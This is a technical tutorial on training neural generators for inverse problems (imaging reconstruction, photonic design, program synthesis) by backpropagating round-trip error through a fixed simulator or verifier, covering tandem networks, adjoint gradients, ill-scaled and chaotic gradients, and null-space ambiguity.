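# Training generators against a fixed verifier or simulator without paired examples

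## The problem and the basic training loop

Solving an inverse problem means finding what would produce a given result, such as the object that produced a scan, the device that would have a required response, or the program that would behave as specified. The opposite direction is usually easy. With the right equations, for example, anyone who knows the object can compute what the scanner would record. Researchers now often train neural networks to solve inverse problems, and the standard method is to show the network many results, each with its correct answer. Often nobody has those answers, but training can use the easy direction instead. The network outputs an answer, a fixed program computes the result that answer would produce, and training penalises the difference between the computed result and the one the network was given.

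The *generator* $g$ is the network being trained. It takes an *input* $y$ (a measurement to explain, a design target, a specification) and returns an *output* $x$ (an image, a design, a program). The *forward model* $f$ is the known map from $x$ back to $y$, and it stays fixed during training. A *simulator* is a forward model implemented as a program that computes what $x$ would do in the world. *Verifier* is a broader term for any fixed procedure that scores $x$ against $y$, such as a simulator plus a comparison, or a suite of software tests.

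In *paired examples*, each $y$ comes with the $x$ that the generator should produce for it. *Unpaired examples* are a collection of real $y$ and a separate collection of real $x$, with no record of which belongs to which. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with Monet's work. We have plenty of Monet paintings and plenty of landscape photographs, but no photographs of the scenes Monet saw as he painted.

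### Three cases

Take the scan first. In X-ray computed tomography (CT), $y$ is the set of readings and $x$ is an image of the body's interior. Without noise, as Carioni, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised approaches based on optimal transport and convex analysis for inverse problems*, write it, each reading is an integral along one line $\ell$ through the body:

$$y(\ell) = \int_{\ell} x(z)\,dz .$$

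The forward model is this sum, repeated over many lines. *Deep Learning Techniques for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (Ongie, Jalal and colleagues, 2020) gives an $f$ for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) that is hardly more complicated. It multiplies the image by the sensitivity of the receiving coil, takes a Fourier transform, and keeps only some of the coefficients. A computer can easily run either model. Recovering $x$ from $y$ is hard because many images fit the same readings once coefficients are dropped, and because a little noise in $y$ can greatly change the recovered $x$.

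Matched pairs are scarce here because the true interior is the very thing that nobody can see. *Self-Supervised Multibeam Sonar Restoration via Coherent Forward Modeling* (2026) deals with an extreme case, in which no clean images of the scene exist at all. Its training data are pairs of sonar recordings of the same scene. The network reconstructs the scene from one recording, $f$ turns the reconstruction back into a recording, and the loss compares that with the other one. (These are pairs of measurements, so they are not paired examples in the sense above: no $x$ appears in them.)

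A design problem can have much the same form. *Training deep neural networks for the inverse design of nanophotonic structures* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) considers a thin film of alternating layers of silicon dioxide and silicon nitride. Here $x$ is the list of layer thicknesses, $y$ is the film's transmission spectrum (how much light gets through at each frequency), and $f$ is an electromagnetic simulation. One run of the simulation computes a film's spectrum, but there is no equally direct way to get from a spectrum to a film, and conventional optimisation often needs hundreds or thousands of runs to find one reasonable design. The pairs are missing for a different reason than in the hospital. An engineer draws the target spectrum without knowing a film that produces it, and finding that film is the design task. Liu and colleagues, for example, asked for films that block light around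 525 terahertz, with the dip in transmission following Gaussian curves of three different widths.

With programs, $y$ might be a list of inputs and the output required for each, $x$ is the program text, and $f$ runs the program on those inputs and records the outputs. Running code is routine, but no formula leads from a table of outputs to a program, and the number of candidate texts grows exponentially with their length. The specification of a new task comes without a solution, and any solution someone has already written is only one of indefinitely many that would work. Program text is also discrete, which matters for training because it can't be adjusted by tiny amounts the way a film's thickness can.

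### The loop

Training repeats four steps.

1. Draw an input $y$ from the available measurements, targets or specifications.
2. Run the generator to get $x = g(y)$, or $x = g(y, z)$ if it also takes random noise $z$.
3. Run the forward model on that output to get $f(x)$.
4. Compare $f(x)$ with $y$, and adjust the generator's parameters, and only those, to shrink the difference.

If $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters, the quantity that training reduces is the *round-trip loss*,

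$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\, \lVert y - f(g_{\theta}(y)) \rVert^2 \,\right],$$

where the average runs over inputs and the squared difference could be any other sensible measure of distance. *Round-trip consistency* means that the loss is near zero. No example of a correct $x$ appears anywhere in the formula. How the comparison in step 4 reaches the parameters depends on $f$. If $f$ is differentiable, the error flows back through it by the chain rule; if $f$ only returns a score, training has to treat the score as a reward.

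Jiang and Fan (2019), in *Simulator-based training of generative models for the inverse design of metasurfaces*, ran a version of this loop with a full electromagnetic solver and no training set. They designed gratings of silicon ridges that deflect light to a chosen angle, dividing each period into 256 segments of silicon or air. At every step, the generator turned random noise into 100 gratings, the solver computed what fraction of the light each one sent in the right direction, and training moved the generator towards the efficient ones. They trained a separate generator for each of 63 combinations of wavelength and angle, so the target affected the score but was not an input to the generator. An earlier version of their method took wavelength and angle as inputs. The best gratings were at least as efficient as those from a standard method that optimises one device at a time with the same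 computing budget.

That standard method belongs to a family of techniques that search for $x$ anew for each $y$ and train no generator. Once trained, a generator is faster because it produces an $x$ for a new $y$ in a single pass. *Optimal Transport driven CycleGAN for Unsupervised Learning in Inverse Problems* (Sim, Oh and colleagues, 2019) points out that the classical approach has to solve its optimisation problem again for each new measurement.

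### Why not simulate the pairs?

Because $f$ is easy to run, one can sample many $x$, run $f$ on each, and train the generator by ordinary regression on the synthetic pairs. This is often the right approach. Ongie and colleagues call it trivial to generate pairs when the forward model is known and real images are available, and they classify a known $f$ together with a collection of real $x$ as paired data. A hospital with an archive of good images and an accurate model of its scanner may not need the loop.

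This method requires a way to sample plausible values of $x$, and in the sonar case there are none to sample. Random pixels produce static, and a network trained to recover static from scans learns little about bodies. Similarly, most random program text crashes when run.

Thin films are easier to sample, since any list of thicknesses within the allowed range describes a film. Liu and colleagues could therefore simulate 500,000 random films, but regression from spectra to films still failed. Films with different layers can have almost the same spectrum, so the pairs gave contradictory targets for similar inputs. Each film has exactly one spectrum, however, so they used simulated pairs to train a network in the other direction, from films to spectra. They then froze this network and used it as $f$ in the loop. A network that imitates a slower simulator is called a *surrogate*. Training with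 a surrogate still requires simulated data, possibly a lot of it, but it doesn't require a designated correct $x$ for each $y$.

Synthetic pairs can require less computation, because they are simulated once and reused throughout training, while the loop runs $f$ at every step. Jiang and Fan trained for 1,000 steps of 100 gratings with two simulations per grating, or about 200,000 simulations for a single target. Their gratings are simple enough that this took ten minutes. For imaging, Ongie and colleagues warn that running even a known forward model inside training can take too much computation to be practical.

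### From two learned maps to one

Checking an answer by converting it back to the original input is an old technique. Human translators translate a text back into its original language to check what was preserved, and Zhu and colleagues note that forward-and-backward checks had been used in video object tracking for decades. The technique became prominent for training without pairs in 2016 and 2017, at first in settings where neither the forward nor the backward mapping was known.

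Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, trained an English-to-French model and a French-to-English model using feedback from each other. One model translates a sentence. A separate language model scores how natural the translation sounds, and the other translation model scores how well the original can be recovered from it. The reward is a weighted sum of the two scores. Because words are discrete, like program text, the model doing the first translation learned from the reward by reinforcement learning rather than from an error passed back through the sentence. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations, the French-to-English model scored 27.50 using 1.2 million sentence pairs, a tenth of those available. Ordinary training scored 22.27 on the same tenth and 27.49 on all 12 million. All the experiments began with models that had already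 been trained on paired sentences, and the paper discusses learning to translate from scratch only as a future possibility.

CycleGAN, the method of Zhu and colleagues, did without pairs altogether. It trains the generator $g$ from $y$ to $x$ and a second network $h$ from $x$ to $y$, using two unpaired collections of images. Discriminators (networks trained to tell generated images from real ones) push each network's outputs to look like real members of the target collection. That alone is too weak, because infinitely many mappings would produce a realistic-looking collection, including ones that pair inputs and outputs at random. So Zhu and colleagues added a *cycle-consistency loss*,

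$$\lVert h(g(y)) - y \rVert_1 + \lVert g(h(x)) - x \rVert_1 ,$$

averaged over both collections. Translating there and back should return the original image.

If $h$ is known, we can replace it with the fixed $f$. The left-hand term then becomes the round-trip loss, and the right-hand term becomes $\lVert g(f(x)) - x \rVert_1$, which is regression on synthetic pairs. The two approaches contrasted earlier are therefore the two terms of one formula, and Sim and colleagues use both when real $x$ are available.

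Several groups made this replacement within a few years. *Adversarial Inverse Graphics Networks* (2017) uses a differentiable renderer, which draws an image from a description of the scene, in place of CycleGAN's second network. For microscopy, *CycleGAN with a Blur Kernel for Deconvolution Microscopy* (Lim, Park and colleagues, 2019) replaces one of the two deep networks with a single linear blur and reports more robust and more efficient training. *Unsupervised Deep Learning Methods for Biological Image Reconstruction and Enhancement* (2021) describes similar work in MRI, where a fixed rule for dropping coefficients replaces the network. Sim and colleagues explain the gain by noting that CycleGAN trains four networks at once, and if one trains badly, the others fail to converge properly. When $f$ is known, only the generator and one discriminator need training.

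Control engineering had the asymmetric version long before this order suggests. *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling* credits Jordan and Rumelhart (1990) with training a controller through a separate model of the system it controls. The trainer knows what outcome the system should reach but not which commands, such as joint torques, would reach it. A model that predicts outcomes from commands converts an error in the outcome into a correction to the commands. The symmetric version is also still in use. *Ouroboros* (2025) jointly trains one network that breaks photographs down into scene properties and another that renders images from those properties, with cycle losses to keep the two consistent.

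Fixing $f$ leaves one fewer network to train and prevents $f$ from adapting to $g$. Two learned maps can satisfy the cycle-consistency loss without matching the true correspondence between inputs and outputs. If $g$ scrambles that correspondence and $h$ reverses the scramble, every round trip still ends where it began. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found a subtler case in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, where they trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. Photographs converted to street maps and back returned almost unchanged, including a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the street map showed as plain grey. The first network had encoded the dots in the street map as a faint high-frequency signal that was invisible to a person but that the return network could decode. Adding noise of about 3 brightness levels in 256 was enough to ruin the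 reconstruction, and so was JPEG compression. During training, the return network also became easier to steer with such signals, so both networks were adapting.

A fixed $f$, such as a blur, stays the same however long the generator trains, so the generator can reach a low loss only by producing an $x$ that $f$ maps to $y$. Such an $x$ may still exploit a weakness in $f$, but training the generator will not make that weakness worse.

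Freezing $f$ also preserves its errors. Training cannot correct them, so where $f$ gets the physics wrong, the generator will be fitted to the wrong physics. *Machine Learning to Foundation Models* (2026), a review of artificial intelligence in nanophotonics, still lists the accuracy of the forward model among the limits on designs made with a frozen surrogate. It also describes a compromise, which is to train the surrogate first and then fine-tune it jointly with the generator. This reduces the mismatch between the binary patterns on which the surrogate was trained and the intermediate values that the generator outputs, but it gives up some of the protection that freezing provided.

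### Inference and design

The scan and the film have the same loop and the same loss, but different goals. The scan is a problem of *inference*, where the task is to find the particular $x$ that caused $y$. The film, like most programming tasks, is a problem of *design*, so any $x$ that yields $y$ will do.

Ambiguity is harmless in design, because if two films have the required spectrum, the engineer can use whichever one the generator returns. In inference, it can cause a serious mistake. An image without the tumour may fit the readings as well as the image with it, and the round-trip loss is then equally low for both.

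A low loss also means something different for measurements and design targets. Ongie and colleagues model a measurement as $y = f(x^{*}) + \varepsilon$, where $x^{*}$ is the true image and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Since $f(x^{*})$ differs from $y$ by exactly the noise, an $x$ that reproduces $y$ perfectly has also fit the noise. A design target contains no noise, but it may be impossible to achieve. For example, there may be no stack of 16 layers with the exact Gaussian dip that Liu and colleagues specified, and they describe their films as meeting the goal reasonably well. The engineer has to decide how close a design must come to the target.

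Errors in $f$ harm both design and reconstruction, but they are easier to discover in design. The engineer can build the film, shine light through it and compare the spectrum with the target. A radiologist usually has no record of the patient's true interior to compare a reconstruction with, which is also why there were no pairs to train on.

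## Training through a forward model that can be differentiated

The fourth step of the training loop uses the error in $y$ to change the generator's parameters. If $f$ is differentiable, the chain rule gives the direction of that change, and one simulated output is enough to compute which way every pixel or layer thickness should move.

### The gradient

Take a single input $y$. The generator returns $x = g_\theta(y)$, and the round trip leaves an error $r = f(x) - y$. A small change $d\theta$ in the parameters moves the output by $J_g\,d\theta$, where the Jacobian $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of each component of $x$ with respect to each parameter. This changes the simulated result by $J_f J_g\,d\theta$, where $J_f$ holds the derivatives of $f(x)$ with respect to $x$. The gradient of the loss $\lVert r\rVert^2$ is therefore

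$$\nabla_\theta \lVert r \rVert^2 = 2\, J_g^{\top} J_f^{\top}\, r .$$

The error $r$ has one entry per measurement. Multiplying it by $J_f^{\top}$ gives a vector with one entry per component of $x$. Up to the factor of 2, each entry is the rate at which the loss increases with that component. Multiplying this vector by $J_g^{\top}$ is ordinary backpropagation through the generator.

Regression on paired examples has the gradient $2 J_g^{\top}(x - x^{*})$, where $x^{*}$ is the known answer. Training through the forward model changes only the vector backpropagated through the network, from $x - x^{*}$ to $J_f^{\top} r$. Holl, Koltun and Thuerey (2021), in *Scale-invariant Learning by Physics Inversion*, write the gradient in the same form and call $J_f^{\top} r$ the adjoint vector. In CT, where each reading sums the image along one line, $J_f^{\top}$ spreads each reading's error back over the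 pixels on its line.

Training requires the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x$, but not with respect to the physical constants inside $f$, because those stay fixed. It also requires an $x$ that can change by small amounts, which rules out program text. Simulators that return no gradient need the methods of a later section.

### Where the derivative comes from

The matrix $J_f$ can be very large. In *JAX-WAVE*, Du, Guo and Pan (2026) train a network to choose the initial pressure pattern that will evolve into a desired wave field. Both are defined on a 64 by 64 grid, so $J_f$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or almost 17 million entries. Training needs only the product $J_f^{\top} r$, but estimating it by slightly changing each grid value in turn would require 4,096 extra simulations per gradient.

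Adjoint methods run the simulation forward and then solve a second, related problem driven by the error. For electromagnetic design, Kang, Suk and Chung (2026) state in *Neural Adjoint Method for Meta-optics* that the derivative with respect to the material at each point is proportional to the real part of a dot product between two fields, one from each solve. Two solves are enough whether the device has ten adjustable parameters or a million. For the wave problem, Du and colleagues show that the same propagation routine can perform the second solve, provided the error is multiplied by the square of the local wave speed beforehand and the result is divided by the same factor afterwards.

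Automatic differentiation computes the product from the simulation program itself, by recording the program's elementary operations and applying the chain rule to them in reverse. For a simulation that advances in time, *Time Without Timesteps* (2026) distinguishes two routes. Unrolling stores the intermediate states, while a continuous adjoint integrates backward across the whole period. Both have to go through time in order.

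Storing every state can exhaust a GPU's memory. *DLO-Lab* (2026), a benchmark for robots that manipulate deformable linear objects such as ropes, has tasks that run for thousands of simulation steps. Its simulator keeps only occasional checkpoints and reruns each segment between them during the backward pass. This takes extra computation but makes the memory requirement independent of the simulation's length. *Integrating Mechanistic and Data-Driven Models for Neurological Disorders through Differentiable Programming* (2026) recommends another way to reduce memory use for solvers that iterate towards the solution of an equation. Implicit differentiation takes the derivative from the equation that holds at the solution, which avoids backpropagating through the iterations.

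Many established solvers are not differentiable. A neural network surrogate can supply the missing gradients because it is differentiable by construction. *NewPINNs* (2026), for example, trains a network to be consistent with a non-differentiable external solver and solves the inverse problem by differentiating only through the network. Kang and colleagues train their surrogate to predict the gradient itself. They estimate that a single three-dimensional optical design can take up to tens of thousands of full simulations, which run for days to weeks, and report that predicted gradients cut the design time from hours to seconds on their test problems. They use the predictions to optimise one device at a time, without a generator.

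### The two square roots of four

A one-line forward model shows what training through $f$ changes. Let $f(x) = x^2$ and $y = 4$. Both $2$ and $-2$ are correct answers, so a fair sample of paired examples contains $(4, 2)$ and $(4, -2)$ equally often. The average squared error of a regression that outputs $x$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x-2)^2 + (x+2)^2\right] = x^2 + 4 ,$$

which is smallest at $x = 0$. Simulating that answer gives $f(0) = 0$, nowhere near 4. Squared-error regression learns the average of the answers it sees, and the average of two correct answers need not be correct.

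The round-trip loss is $(x^2 - 4)^2$, and it is zero at either root. Its derivative is

$$\frac{d}{dx}(x^2-4)^2 = 4x\,(x^2-4) ,$$

so a generator that starts at $x = 1$ moves up towards 2 and one that starts at $x = -1$ moves down towards $-2$. Neither has any reason to compromise between the roots.

The derivative also vanishes at $x = 0$, where the loss is 16. The error there is $-4$, but the chain rule multiplies it by $f'(0) = 0$, so the generator receives no gradient. This point is a local maximum of the loss, so training stays there only if it lands on it exactly. Training can still be slow nearby, because the gradient at $x = 0.01$ is 75 times weaker than at $x = 1$. Regression also learned the answer $x = 0$, so warming up a generator on contradictory pairs could give it the worst starting point.

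In the online textbook *Physics-based Deep Learning*, Thuerey, Holl and colleagues (2021) train a small network to find square roots of values between 0 and 1. They label 200 random values with the positive or negative root, chosen at random. The network trained on these labels returns values close to zero throughout. They train a second network with the same architecture by squaring its output and comparing the result with the input. This network follows one branch of the root well from about 0.1 upwards but does badly near zero, which they attribute partly to its small size and partly to larger values contributing more to the loss.

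The second network never finds the other branch. Without a random input, a generator returns only one $x$ for each $y$, and once that $x$ has a round-trip loss of zero, training has no error left to correct. Which branch it finds depends on the random initial weights, and Thuerey and colleagues invite readers to rerun the example and see the branch change. *Deep learning in nano-photonics* (Wiecha, Arbouet and colleagues, 2021) describes the restriction to one solution as a drawback of the approach. Gold rods of several lengths can attenuate light equally, but a generator trained this way gives the designer only one of those lengths. To return several, a generator needs a random input, which a later section covers.

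### Tandem networks

Liu and colleagues brought this method to the design of optical structures in 2017, calling it a *tandem network*. In their main test, a network took a transmission spectrum sampled at 200 frequencies and predicted the thickness of each layer in a 20-layer film. When they trained it directly on 500,000 simulated films, its error barely fell in 15,000 passes over the data, and neither a larger network nor a different learning rate helped.

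Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the contradictory examples by deleting one of any two films whose spectra were closer than a threshold. This left only 26.1% of the data, and training hardly improved.

A smaller experiment in their supplement shows why. They took a function from eight numbers to four and wrote two different rules for inverting it, both correct. A network trained on examples from either rule alone learned well, but one trained on the two sets together failed, even though no $y$ occurred twice. Deleting near-duplicates therefore doesn't solve the problem, because examples that follow different rules still conflict wherever the network has to interpolate between them. Regression can work on an ambiguous problem if every answer in the data follows the same rule, such as always giving the positive square root, but nobody knows such a rule in advance for a film of 20 layers.

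Liu and colleagues built the tandem network by connecting an inverse network, with the same layer sizes as before, to their frozen surrogate, which had learned from simulated pairs to predict a film's spectrum. Test error now fell rapidly, and the designs' spectra came much closer to the required ones. They measured test error through the frozen network, so it does not include that network's own mistakes. A later section examines this weakness.

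The trained system designed the three films with Gaussian dips described earlier, each in a fraction of a second, using 16 layers of at most 150 nanometres each. In the targets, transmission falls to 20% at the centre of the dip, and the dips have standard deviations of 75, 37.5 and 18.75 terahertz. The films for the two narrower dips differ by at most 32 nanometres in the thickness of any layer. Similar targets received similar films, as one would expect from a continuous function whose answers all come from one branch of the possible solutions.

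Liu and colleagues' second task was to delay the phase of light by a separately chosen angle at each of three wavelengths, one red, one green and one blue. The structure had three layers with a slot in each, giving nine adjustable dimensions, and training used 750,000 simulated examples. The mean error was 16.0 degrees; random guessing would give 90. In one case the target was 163.0, −72.6 and −4.2 degrees, and the design achieved 153.9, −88.6 and −3.0. The intended use was a three-colour hologram, for which this accuracy may or may not be good enough.

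The arrangement is still in use. *Machine Learning to Foundation Models*, the 2026 review of nanophotonics, describes a successor that computes four dimensions for a metasurface from 101 sampled values of its response within milliseconds. Another, for ultraviolet and visible light, chooses the material as well as the geometry and takes fabrication limits into account. According to the review, the accuracy of the frozen network and the range of its training data both limit reliability. The review also covers hybrids such as DeepAdjoint, in which a trained network proposes a structure, a full simulation checks it, and adjoint optimisation improves it.

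### Real solvers in the training loop

Since 2017, differentiable solvers have made learned surrogates optional in some fields. *Inverse Design in Nanophotonics via Representation Learning* (2025) lists end-to-end differentiable electromagnetic simulators among recent advances. *Harnessing AI for Inverse Partial Differential Equation Problems* (2026) divides optimisation-based design methods into those that use the physical equations directly and those that replace them with learned surrogates.

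Du and colleagues give a detailed recent example of the first kind. Their generator takes a desired wave field and a map of the wave speed in the medium, and returns an initial pressure between −1 and 1 at each grid point. A solver written in JAX, a library with automatic differentiation, advances the pressure through 160 time steps, and the error in the final field is backpropagated through all of them. Training used 65,536 combinations of target and medium, with no examples of correct initial pressures. A small penalty on the size of the pressure makes the best answer unique, so ambiguity did not rule out regression. But regression would have required solving an optimisation problem for every training example first, which the differentiable solver made unnecessary.

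On unseen media, the trained generator missed the target field by 4.77% when the target was simulated from a permissible initial pressure, and by 25.24% when it was a drawn shape such as a set of spots or lines. To find out how much of this error came from the generator, Du and colleagues also carefully optimised a smaller set of cases numerically. Numerical optimisation reached an error of 0.21% on the simulated fields, which are attainable, and 14.15% on the drawn shapes, compared with 4.30% and 25.37% for the generator. So more than half of the generator's error on drawn shapes remains even with thorough optimisation under the same limits and penalty.

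Du and colleagues also used their knowledge of the forward model $f$ to design the generator. Because $f$ is linear, reversing the sign of the target reverses the sign of the best initial pressure. Building this rule into the generator cut its error by 28.6% on attainable fields and by 9.0% on drawn shapes, but made each training update take about 1.7 times as long.

A generator trained through an exact solver can still be unreliable on media unlike those in its training set. Here, training covered media made of layers or of sharp-edged inclusions. When the wave speed varied smoothly instead, the generator's error on attainable fields doubled to 9.63%, although the solver handles such media well.

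Whether a generator is worth training depends on how often and how urgently someone needs an answer. Given 5 milliseconds per query, the generator's average error was 18.79%, compared with 34.18% for FISTA, an accelerated gradient method that starts afresh on each target. FISTA matched the generator when given 10 milliseconds and reached 11.84% when given 20. Du and colleagues estimate that the generator must answer about 141,000 queries to save as much computation as its training used, not counting data preparation and model selection. A laboratory that designs only a few dozen wave fields is better off using FISTA.

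Training through a computationally intensive solver can take a prohibitive amount of compute. *Physics-guided diffusion models for inverse design of disordered metamaterials* (2026) argues for leaving the solver out of training. Its generator learns what plausible structures look like from unlabelled examples, and the differentiable solver guides it only when generating a design. This avoids backpropagating through the solver for every training batch, but each new design requires solver runs.

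### Badly scaled gradients

In the example $f(x) = x^2$, the gradient vanishes at one point. A more common problem is that the gradient is far larger for some inputs, or in some directions of $x$, than for others. Holl and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x) = e^x$ and targets between 0 and 1. Near the correct answer $x = \log y$, an error of $\delta$ in $x$ produces a gradient of roughly $y^2\delta$ in the half-squared loss they use. The same error therefore produces a gradient 10,000 times smaller for $y = 0.01$ than for $y = 1$, so the network learns the large targets and neglects the small ones. Normalisation inside the network can't correct this, because the distortion comes from $f$, which is fixed.

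The wave problem has weak directions instead of weak targets. In a uniform medium with wave speed 1, a sine pattern with $k$ and $l$ half-waves along the two sides of the square returns after time $T$ multiplied by $\cos(\pi T\sqrt{k^2+l^2})$. At $T = 0.2$, the pattern with $k=1$ and $l=2$ returns at about 17% of its strength. The gradient contains this factor twice, once from $f$ and once from $J_f^{\top}$, so an error in that pattern appears in the gradient at only about 3% of its size. After four steps of FISTA on targets made of such low patterns, Du and colleagues found an error of 38.69%, nearly all of it in three weak patterns. Their trained networks were within 2.8%. The networks had already made the slow progress along these directions over thousands of training updates, while FISTA has to repeat it for every target.

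Second-order optimisers such as Newton's method rescale weak directions by dividing by the curvature, but this can fail when training a network. *Half-Inverse Gradients for Physical Deep Learning* (2022) trains a network with seven hidden neurons on a loss in which one component counts for much less than the other. Adam, a standard first-order optimiser, eventually stops improving. Gauss–Newton, a second-order method, also stops improving, because inverting the weak component produces updates so large that they saturate the neurons.

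Holl and colleagues separate the inverse solver's step from the network's update. The solver starts from the generator's current output $x_0$ and takes a step to a better value $\tilde{x}$. The network then takes an ordinary training step on $\lVert x_0 - \tilde{x}\rVert^2$, with $\tilde{x}$ held constant. This is regression again, but the solver recomputes the target each time from the network's latest output. A generator that currently outputs 1.5 for the square root of 4 gets a positive target, so the two roots don't average out.

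Holl and colleagues tested the method on fluid flow, where the generator had to infer a fluid's initial velocity from the position of a dye before and after. It needed 55 iterations to match what Adam reached in 20,000. The method requires an inverse solver good enough to supply the steps, which can take specialist knowledge for complex equations. It also weighs all examples equally in terms of $x$, so the round-trip loss may end up higher. This is worthwhile for inference, where the aim is accuracy in $x$. The plain gradient may be better when only the resulting $y$ matters, as they acknowledge for some control tasks.

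### Long and chaotic simulations

A simulation of $T$ time steps is a chain of $T$ maps, so its Jacobian is a product, $J_f = J_T \cdots J_2 J_1$. The number of steps matters less than what each step does to small differences. Over 160 steps, a small disturbance that grew by 10% at each step would end up about 4 million times larger, and one that shrank by 10% at each step would almost vanish. The solver of Du and colleagues also takes 160 steps, but they prove that it can't amplify a disturbance by more than the ratio of the highest to the lowest wave speed, which is about 2.3 in their media.

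Chaotic systems are the bad case. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) defines the largest Lyapunov exponent as the long-run growth rate of this product,

$$\lambda_{\max} = \limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\log\lVert J_T\cdots J_1\rVert ,$$

and a chaotic system has $\lambda_{\max} > 0$. Small differences then grow by a factor of $e$ in each period of $1/\lambda_{\max}$, called the Lyapunov time, and so do gradients. *Data-driven Random-feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-time Systems* (2026) shows the growth in a network trained on Lorenz-63, a standard three-variable chaotic system, and finds that it comes from the dynamics and does not depend on the numerical solver. More careful differentiation can't cure it, because the gradient is already correct. It describes the slope of the loss over such a tiny neighbourhood of $x$ that a step of any useful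 size goes somewhere else entirely.

Some remedies limit the size of the gradients. *DDBot* (2025), about a robot that digs in granular material, tries clipping, rescaling and normalising the gradients of key variables in its simulator. Schnell and Thuerey (2024), in *Stabilizing Backpropagation Through Time to Learn Complex Physics*, instead change the backward pass. Since the simulator usually has a balanced gradient flow and the network does not, they block some of the paths by which errors travel back and compare the remaining signals component by component. This does not move the minima, but the resulting updates are no longer the gradient of any function. On three control problems, their method kept working as the tasks became harder, while the ordinary gradient lost the precision the tasks required.

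Other methods shorten the chain. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) follows Short-Horizon Actor-Critic, which backpropagates through a short stretch of the simulation and uses a separately trained network to estimate the consequences after that. *Neuroll* (2026), a neural hair simulator, compares training with and without gradients that cross between frames. Without them, memory use no longer grows with the number of frames, and the network still trains on the states its own predictions lead to. The default version keeps these gradients but limits the randomly varied horizon to about ten frames.

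Cutting the chain works for these systems because the network acts, and can be corrected, at every step. A generator that sets only the initial state, like the one for wave fields, gets no training signal if the cut falls between its output and the loss. It would also need a loss on earlier states, or a target that stays predictable despite chaos. *Position* (2026), an argument for using dynamical systems theory in time-series modelling, mentions a loss based on long-term statistics as an alternative to matching a trajectory. In design, this would mean specifying a flow with a certain average drag instead of one that reaches a prescribed state at a prescribed moment.

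## What round-trip consistency leaves undetermined

Suppose the forward model adds two numbers, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, and the generator receives $y = 4$. The outputs $(2, 2)$, $(4, 0)$ and $(100, -96)$ all have zero round-trip loss. The square-root example had two separate correct answers, but here they form a whole line, because adding $t$ to $x_1$ and subtracting it from $x_2$ leaves the sum unchanged. The loss is zero everywhere on that line, so it doesn't determine which point the generator learns to output.

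### The null space

Many forward models in imaging are linear, $f(x) = Ax$, where the matrix $A$ has $m$ rows (one per measurement) and $n$ columns (one per unknown). The *null space* of $A$ is the set of all $v$ with $Av = 0$. Adding a nonzero $v$ from this set changes the generator's output $x$ but not the measurement $Ax$. For the sum of two numbers, $A = (1 \;\; 1)$ and the null space consists of the pairs $(t, -t)$. When $m < n$, the null space has at least $n - m$ dimensions.

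Out of all the $x$ that fit $y$, the *pseudo-inverse* $A^{\dagger}$ picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which has no null-space part. For $y = 4$ this is $(2, 2)$. Chen, Tachella and Davies (2021), in *Equivariant Imaging*, prove that a generator can add anything from the null space to it and remain perfectly consistent. Let $v(y)$ be any function with values in the null space, and let $g(y) = A^{\dagger}y + v(y)$. Then

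$$A\,g(y) = AA^{\dagger}y + A\,v(y) = y + 0 = y ,$$

since $AA^{\dagger}$ is the identity when no measurement is redundant. The converse also holds. If $A\,g(y) = y$, then $A$ maps the difference $g(y) - A^{\dagger}y$ to zero, so the difference lies in the null space. Consistency therefore fixes one part of the output exactly and puts no constraint at all on the other.

More data doesn't help, because the same $g$ has zero loss on every $y$. For the same reason, testing the generator on held-out measurements will not expose a bad $v$.

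In practice the null-space part comes from the network's architecture, its initial weights and the optimiser. Chen and colleagues deleted 30% of the pixels from a set of photographs, always at the same positions, and trained a network on the round-trip loss alone. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure on which 10 decibels more means a tenfold smaller mean squared error, was 5.84 dB. The pseudo-inverse, which fills the missing pixels with zeros, had the same score. Some convolutional networks produce plausible images when fitted to a single measurement, an effect known as the deep image prior. But Tachella and Davies (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data*, caution that the effect depends heavily on the architecture and that researchers understand it poorly.

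As with the thin films, this ambiguity is harmless in design only if every consistent output is acceptable. An engineer who needs two resistors in series with a total of 4 ohms can use $(2, 2)$ or $(4, 0)$, but cannot build $(100, -96)$. The engineer has to put any further requirement, such as nonnegative resistance, into the generator or the loss.

Suppose two parcels weigh 4 kilograms together and we want the weight of each. Requiring positive weights rules out $(100, -96)$, but the total doesn't show which parcel is heavier, and neither do the totals of a million other pairs. Something besides round-trip consistency has to determine $v$. A collection of clean examples can do this even if they are unpaired, as the next section describes. Sometimes the measurements alone are enough, if they don't all miss the same information about $x$ or if the set of plausible $x$ has a known symmetry.

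### Learning from several forward models

Suppose we measure the total weight of some pairs of parcels and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ for others, but never both for the same pair. If every difference is zero, the parcels in a pair evidently always weigh the same, so a new total of 4 must mean $(2, 2)$. We can interpret the totals because we can infer from the differences which $x$ are plausible.

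Real data often comes from several forward models. An MRI scanner may record different Fourier coefficients in different scans, and damaged photographs may be missing different pixels. Tachella and Davies give a necessary condition for learning from $K$ forward models $A_1, \dots, A_K$. The matrix formed by stacking them must have rank $n$, which requires at least $n/m$ models. Otherwise, some part of $x$ would remain undetermined even if every model measured the same object.

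The loss also has to make use of this variety, and the plain round-trip loss doesn't. A generator that receives both $y$ and the forward model that produced it can return $A^{\dagger}y$ every time, with zero loss and nothing learned about plausible images. A *splitting loss* prevents this by hiding some of the measurements. It divides $y$ into a visible part $y_1$, with forward model $A_1$, and a hidden remainder, and asks the generator to reproduce all of $y$ from the visible part:

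$$\lVert A\,g(y_1, A_1) - y \rVert^2 .$$

Without noise, the expected value of this loss equals, up to a constant factor, a weighted squared error in $x$ itself,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g - x)^{\top} Q\,(g - x)\right], \qquad Q = \mathbb{E}\left[A^{\top}A \mid A_1\right],$$

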